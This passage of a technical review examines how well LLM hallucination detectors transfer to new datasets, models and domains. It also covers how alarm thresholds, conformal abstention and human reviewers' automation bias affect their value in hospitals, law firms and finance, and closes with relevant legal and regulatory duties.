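In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) report much better transfer. They trained a small network on hidden states from a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B to predict whether the model's answer was correct. One version reads only the question, so it can run before the model answers. The other also reads the answer.

The detector was trained on one of four question sets and tested on the others. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 for the version that reads only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 for the one that also reads the answer. The layer stayed fixed because choosing the best one for each new set would have used information from the test data.

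These are good results, but the shifts were fairly mild. All four sets require the model to answer from memory. Three consist of short factual questions, and the fourth of multiple-choice questions on professional subjects. Bhatnagar and colleagues conclude that users can train one detector and deploy it on diverse questions without retraining. That goes beyond the evidence, since they did not test summaries or answers based on documents. They also say that the detector cannot catch errors caused by false training data or faulty reasoning. It could therefore miss an outdated filing deadline that the model repeats from its training data.

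A detector that reads only the question may also learn which questions are hard instead of what the model knows. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes a model that makes more mistakes about history than about other subjects. A detector could learn to flag history questions, including one about Abraham Lincoln that the model can answer. This shortcut could still work on a new dataset if its questions cover the same subjects.

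Other papers have found weaker transfer between question sets. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors on two sets and tested them on a third. Neither the paper's new method nor an ordinary probe transferred robustly, which it attributes to differences in answer format and type of error. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also found that detectors trained in one domain did not generalize to others.

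Changing the model that wrote the answers seems to matter much less. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses one model's hidden states to judge RAGTruth answers written by six other models. Leaving one model's answers out of training changed the AUROC on those answers by less than 0.03 in either direction. Obeso and colleagues likewise found that their probes lost little accuracy on other models' answers. A customer could therefore reasonably hope that a detector will keep working after a change of model, provided the task stays the same.

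### From general text to biomedical claims

The hardest transfer test applies a detector to a specialist field. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained the text classifier DeBERTa on HaluEval to judge whether a source supports an answer. Its AUROC was 0.977 on new HaluEval examples but 0.515 on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims paired with research abstracts.

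The classifier flagged nearly every biomedical claim. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.517. Because about 35% of the claims were false, flagging every claim would give about the same score.

Chundru and Biswas then tried three ways of adapting the detector with 484 biomedical training examples:

| Detector | AUROC on biomedical claims |
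|---|---|
| Trained on HaluEval only | 0.515 |
| DeBERTa trained on biomedical claims only | 0.582 |
| DeBERTa trained on HaluEval, then on biomedical claims | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT trained on biomedical claims | 0.808 |

PubMedBERT was pretrained on medical papers, which seems to have helped more than the 21,000 general training examples from HaluEval did. The test set had only 106 claims, so the 0.808 could easily be off by nearly 0.1, but the lead over the other detectors is large.

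One reason for the poor transfer may be that the original detector hardly needed the source for some tasks. When Chundru and Biswas removed the source passages from HaluEval, the detector's F1 score fell only from 0.97 to 0.96 for question answering, but from 0.96 to 0.73 for summaries. They conclude that the detector compares answers with evidence. That seems fair for summaries, but for question answering the detector must have relied mostly on the question and answer.

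SciFact differs from HaluEval in its false statements as well as its subject. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's hallucinated answers, while SciFact's false claims are scientific statements that an abstract contradicts. The drop therefore combines the effects of a new vocabulary, a new writing style and a new kind of error.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the tests by what changed between training and testing.

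| What changed | Source | AUROC on the new data |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the answers | *Grounding Probes* | Within 0.03 of the original |
| The set of questions answered from memory | Bhatnagar and colleagues | Mostly 0.75–0.93 (reading question and answer) |
| The dataset of questions about supplied passages or documents | Dubanowska and colleagues | 0.48–0.55 |
| The subject, style and kind of error | Chundru and Biswas | 0.515, down from 0.977 |

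Some of the differences probably arise because the errors have different causes. When a model answers trivia from memory, many of its mistakes come from missing knowledge, and its hidden states may contain similar signs of uncertainty whatever the topic. A model that summarizes a chart is given the facts, so its mistakes are more often misreadings or unsupported additions. A detector that learned to recognize missing knowledge is unlikely to catch these.

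Shortcuts explain another part. A detector that relies on task type, word position or writing style can do well on new data if these features also correlate with errors there. It fails when they don't, and its score on the original data can't be used to predict this failure.

Even on a single dataset, some errors are hard to detect from a model's hidden states or uncertainty. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes questions about scientists that a model gets wrong even though it can answer questions about the separate facts. Detectors using hidden states had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66, and those using uncertainty had 0.53 to 0.58. A check against complete profiles of the scientists reached 0.987. Real sources are rarely complete, so this comparison favors checking against evidence. Access to evidence also isn't enough by itself, since Chundru and Biswas' detector had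 the right abstracts and did no better than chance.

Bhatnagar and colleagues' results are therefore somewhat encouraging for a law firm that uses a model to answer questions from memory, but a hospital that uses one to summarize charts has less reason to trust a detector trained elsewhere. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend that researchers test a detector on a dataset it wasn't trained on and compare it with a simple rule, and either organization could do the same. If flagging every long summary catches as many errors as the detector does, at the same rate of false alarms, the detector adds nothing.

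## Thresholds, abstention and human review

A detector only produces scores, even when it works well on new data. A hospital or law firm still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm, decide what happens after an alarm, and find people who will catch the errors. The right choices depend on how common errors are and how much harm they do, so a detector that saves one office a lot of work may be useless to another.

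### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a hospital runs a detector on 10,000 sentences from model-written notes. The detector catches 80% of hallucinated sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 1.47% of the sentences are hallucinated, the rate that Asgari and colleagues found, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 118 | 29 | 147 |
| Accurate | 985 | 8,868 | 9,853 |
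| Total | 1,103 | 8,897 | 10,000 |

Only 10.7% of flagged sentences are hallucinated, but the detector is still informative because the rate among unflagged sentences is 0.33%. But a doctor who finds about eight false alarms for every real error may stop reading flagged sentences carefully.

If a share *r* of sentences is hallucinated, and the detector flags a share *c* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then

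share of alarms that are right = *rc* / [*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*]

On a test set where half the answers are hallucinated, the same detector would be right in 89% of its alarms. HaluEval has this balance, but Chundru and Biswas note that real use does not. The AUROC would be the same in both settings, so a hospital can't use it to predict how many alarms will be false.

A detector's probability can mislead for the same reason. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of hallucination on balanced data, or odds of 9 to 1. In the hospital's notes, hallucinated sentences are 67 times rarer than accurate ones, so the odds fall to 9 to 67, a probability of about 12%. Chundru and Biswas calibrated their detector by dividing its logits by 1.69, which makes the probabilities more accurate without changing their ranking. They did this on balanced data, so a hospital would still have to correct for its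 own error rate.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a statement is false, *M* the cost of an error that gets through, *R* the cost of a check, and *h* the chance that the reviewer catches the error. Without a check, the expected cost is *pM*. With one, it is *R* + *p*(1 − *h*)*M*. The check is therefore worthwhile when

*p* > *R* / (*hM*)

Say it costs $1 of a doctor's time to compare a sentence with the chart, a missed error costs $100 on average, and the doctor always catches errors. The threshold is then a 1% probability of error, so the doctor should check the flagged sentences and skip the rest. This costs about $4,000 for the 10,000 sentences, including the cost of the 29 missed errors. Checking everything would cost $10,000, and checking nothing would cost $14,700.

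If a missed error costs $1,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Even an unflagged sentence is more likely than that to be wrong, so the doctor should check every sentence and the detector saves no work. If a missed error costs only $5, even the flagged sentences aren't worth checking. This detector changes what the doctor should do only if a missed error costs between about nine and 300 times as much as a check.

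Legal and financial work can fall on opposite sides of that range. Suppose the same detector checks citations in a court brief and sentences in an internal digest of market news, and 2% of each are false. A flagged item then has a 14% chance of being false, and an unflagged item has a 0.45% chance.

| | Court brief | Internal digest |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a check | $50 | $5 |
| Cost of a missed error | $20,000 | $20 |
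| Threshold | 0.25% | 25% |
| What to check | Every citation | Nothing |

The investment firm would need a much lower threshold for a letter telling a client what a fund charges. A hospital should likewise set separate thresholds for drug doses and appointment times, because averaging the harm from errors across both would hide the difference.

By the same reasoning, a system should withhold an answer when the answer's chance of being wrong exceeds *W*/*M*, where *W* is the loss from having a person do the work instead and *M* is the loss from a wrong answer. The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks follow the same logic.

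Lawyers disagree about whether the time spent checking AI output cancels the benefit of using it. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) criticizes a paper that claims it does, partly because the paper doesn't measure how lawyers spend their time. It also argues that verification is part of the lawyer's job anyway. This is partly right, since a lawyer should read a case before citing it, however she found it. But the tool can also give her more cases to read. If she reads 40 cases for ten minutes each and discards half, which she would never have considered without the tool, she has spent more than three hours on unnecessary reading. A tool that saves her three hours of drafting would then save no time overall.

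### How conformal methods set a threshold

An organization that can't quantify the harm from errors can choose an acceptable error rate and use past cases to find the threshold that meets it. Conformal prediction is a standard way to do this. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies it to multiple-choice questions. Each past question's score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, so a high score means the model gave that answer a low probability.

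Suppose a hospital has 99 past questions and wants 90% coverage. It takes the 90th smallest of their scores, say 0.7, as the threshold. For each new question, the software returns every option with a score of 0.7 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.3. If the options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.35, 0.1 and 0.05, it returns the first two.

If the new question comes from the same distribution as the 99 old ones, the set of returned options will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. The new question's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the right answer is in the set. This holds however good or bad the model is, but a poor model returns larger sets.

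The guarantee holds only on average. If one question in seven concerns a rare disease, coverage could be 60% on those questions and 95% on questions about common diseases, and the overall rate would still be 90%.

Conformal abstention applies the same idea to a single answer, which the model gives only if its confidence passes a threshold set using past cases. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) provides two guarantees, one on how often the model answers and one on how often those answers are correct. Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the method's answers were correct, a higher rate than for the methods it was compared with. The remaining quarter were wrong, so a valid guarantee can still be too weak for hospital use.

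### How a shift breaks the guarantee

The argument about ranks fails if new questions differ from the old ones. Suppose a hospital wants at most 7% of its model's answers to be wrong. It has graded 1,000 past answers that passed the threshold, 900 about adults and 100 about children. The model got 5% of the adult answers and 20% of the child answers wrong, for an overall error rate of 6.5%. Then a new clinic starts using the model, and half of its questions are about children. The error rate there is 12.5%, although the model abstains no more often than before.

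Lin, Li and colleagues measured how often a threshold set on one subject misses its coverage target on another, using 17 subjects and 16 older open models. For every model, coverage was well below the 90% target in some of the 272 subject pairings. For several models, more than half of the pairings missed the target.

A hospital can correct for a known shift by reweighting its past cases, as in the earlier example of short and long notes. Here, each old question about children gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each one about adults gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. This gives the correct error rate, 12.5%, but the estimate is less precise. A common measure of how many cases a weighted sample is worth is

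effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

which here is about 360, down from 1,000.

The weights are unknown for free text, so Lin, Li and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier on prompt embeddings to tell old prompts from new ones. An old prompt that the classifier mistakes for a new one gets a high weight. This raised median coverage for every model, mostly by returning longer lists of options. A list of all six options always contains the right answer but doesn't help anyone choose. The researchers warn users not to take a longer list as a sign that the model has become more reliable.

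Reweighting can't fix every shift. If the past cases include no children, reweighting those cases can't show how well the model performs on children. If a legislature shortens a filing deadline, the questions look the same as before, so every weight stays at 1 and the old error rate appears to hold, even though the correct answer about the deadline has changed.

A system can also meet any error limit by refusing nearly every question, so a hospital may want to require a minimum answer rate as well. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, studied when software can guarantee both under a shift. Let *s* be the gap between the answer rate the hospital requires and the highest rate achievable within its error limit. Leaving out constants, a guarantee becomes possible when *s* is at least about

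√(β/*n*)/κ + √(β/*m*) + ρ/κ

where β is the required answer rate, *n* is the number of graded old cases, *m* is the number of ungraded new ones, κ depends on the task, and ρ reflects uncertainty about the shift itself. Halving the first two terms takes four times as much data. More data of either kind doesn't remove the third.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues' method certified 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when given the exact weights, but only eight when it had to estimate them. It never issued a false certificate. Simpler methods without the double guarantee broke the limits in many settings, including 662 for one that treated its estimates as exact. When the researchers moved from questions about Wikipedia passages to questions about news articles, their method certified nothing.

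Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold as feedback arrives. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests this approach with GPT-5.4 on questions that switch between two trivia sets. In a hospital, though, feedback arrives only if someone checks the answers.

### Matching the response to the failure

When an alarm flags a statement as possibly false, that statement should be checked. If a draft note mentions a penicillin allergy, for example, software can search the chart and delete the claim if nothing supports it. If the alarm is about an unfamiliar input, there may be no particular claim to check, so the case should go to a qualified person. A hospital that has tested its model only on upright films should send a film of a patient lying down to a radiologist, and a law firm that hasn't tested its model on Mississippi law should send a Mississippi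 question to someone who knows that law.

If the unfamiliar cases keep coming, the organization has to test the system on them. Suppose staff grade 100 of the new films and find 15 errors. The true error rate is then probably between 9% and 23%, which is clearly worse than a 5% rate on upright films. The organization can then decide whether to retrain the model, raise the threshold for the new films or stop using the system on them.

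Seegmiller and Preum recommend monitoring users' prompts after deployment. Their method compares 1,000 old prompts with 1,000 new ones and requires no graded answers, so it takes little work to repeat every month. But it can't replace grading, because it can miss harmful shifts, as it did with new types of user.

Retrieving evidence can help with both failures when the model lacks a fact. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) introduces CORA, a dermatology system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judges whether it has found enough evidence, and searches again if not. On exam questions where it found enough, CORA raised GPT-5's accuracy only from 92.7% to 93.0%. On questions about cases published after the model's training, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.5%. For the weaker Gemma 3, the gains were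 8.6 and 22.7 percentage points, respectively. The newer questions also required written answers, so their novelty may not fully explain the larger gains.

CORA found enough evidence within three rounds for 45.5% of the exam questions. If it answered only those, doctors would get no answer more than half the time.

### Whether people catch the errors

Chanda and colleagues then had 46 physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing the answer and sources from a version of CORA that used Llama-4 Scout. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

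Physicians were much less likely to catch CORA's errors when they thought a source supported its answer. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one source supported CORA's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they found no support. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. Still, this is a bad sign for any system that relies on citations to keep doctors alert, because a wrong answer is harder to catch when it comes with a plausible source.

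The format of a model's answer also seems to affect how often reviewers repeat its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and, for most participants, advice from GPT-4. When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses and put a wrong one first, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. When it offered a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning, they gave its wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time.

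Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate overall, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without advice. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians spot errors, but radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong advice about as rarely. The reasoning may therefore have helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct advice. GPT-4 also made different mistakes in each format, which makes the formats harder to compare.

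Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, probably far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Rarer errors might be even harder to catch, since readers would have less reason to expect them.

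#### Warnings and colored lights

Training in AI doesn't prevent these mistakes either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose advice was error-free.

A warning about the particular case may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one alongside a general warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six cases with optional ChatGPT-5.1 advice. The advice contained a serious planted error in three of the cases. The general warning stated ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The case-specific warning was a traffic light and a numerical rating, based on the average judgment of three other language models.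 Physicians who saw both warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is one of the few direct tests of a detector with the people who use it, and the result is encouraging. But the trial doesn't separate the effect of the general statement from that of the traffic light. Half the cases in the trial also contained an error, so a red light was much more likely to be right than it would be in the hospital where only one alarm in nine is right.

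General warnings have uneven effects. Scientific American reports an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math. The warning about summaries led students to check them significantly more often. The warning about math had no significant effect, and some students said they already trusted the AI's math. None of these experiments tested financial analysts, but the math result is a concern for them because a miscalculated growth rate is easy to trust, even though it is also easy to check.

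#### Omissions and ignored advice

Reviewers also have to notice what an answer leaves out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on real requests that doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the system, the AI made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions.

In the same study, 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without GPT-5.4. The model improved their plans, but they often left out its valuable recommendations. Besides relying too much on a model, reviewers can therefore also reject its good advice, and a detector with many false alarms might encourage this.

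How physicians behave in ordinary clinics is less clear. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The paper presents this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. The result doesn't show whether they would have caught an error, because a doctor can copy one wrong detail without changing the overall style of her notes.

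#### Checking legal work

Errors in AI-assisted legal work can take a long time to find. In LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI*, a teacher describes missing several plausible inaccuracies in students' AI-assisted assignments at first, and finding them only after spending hours on each one. Busy lawyers may check carefully at first and gradually stop, which the article calls "verification drift".

Late AI editing can also harm good work. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes an experiment in which about 100 law students used AI to revise their own memos. Weaker drafts often improved, but stronger ones sometimes got worse. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, the students had only 20 minutes and used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiment measured memo quality, not whether students caught false statements, but it suggests that a rushed final review can leave a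 document worse.

Software can do some of the checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested AI agents on 1,300 excerpts from briefs with planted errors. The best agent had an F1 score of 68.8%, and misrepresented content was the hardest error to detect. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models accept a citation to the right case even when the cited page doesn't support the claim. A lawyer who used such software would still have to read the cases.

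Some people can't check citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* urges courts to make official versions of their opinions free, partly because people without a lawyer often can't get them. People without a lawyer account for more than half of the American decisions in Charlotin's database.

These results affect the choice of threshold. If reviewers in the first example caught 65% of the hallucinations that the detector flagged, they would stop about 76 of the 147, or roughly half. The threshold at which a check is worthwhile would also rise from 1% to about 1.5%, because a less reliable check catches fewer errors.

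### Official duties to check and monitor

American courts place the duty to check on whoever signs a filing. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The rule also applies to people representing themselves, and it makes no exception for AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. Using a specialized legal product doesn't remove the duty. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes a federal appeals court finding errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel.

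Medical device law focuses more on monitoring. Article 83 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to actively and systematically collect data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime. In the United States, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for future changes, so a manufacturer can make them without a new application each time. A tool that only summarizes notes may fall outside both provisions.

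The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms, reminded its members in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its existing rules apply to generative AI. Rule 3110, for example, requires firms to supervise their employees' work. If a firm uses generative AI for that supervision, its policies should address the model's reliability and accuracy, according to the notice.

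None of these provisions sets a maximum hallucination rate or prescribes a test for distribution shift, so organizations have to choose their own limits and tests, and their staff may not be ready to do so. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) argues in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* that clinicians need to recognize hallucinations and notice when a model is being used outside the conditions it was validated for, but found no validated test of whether they can.
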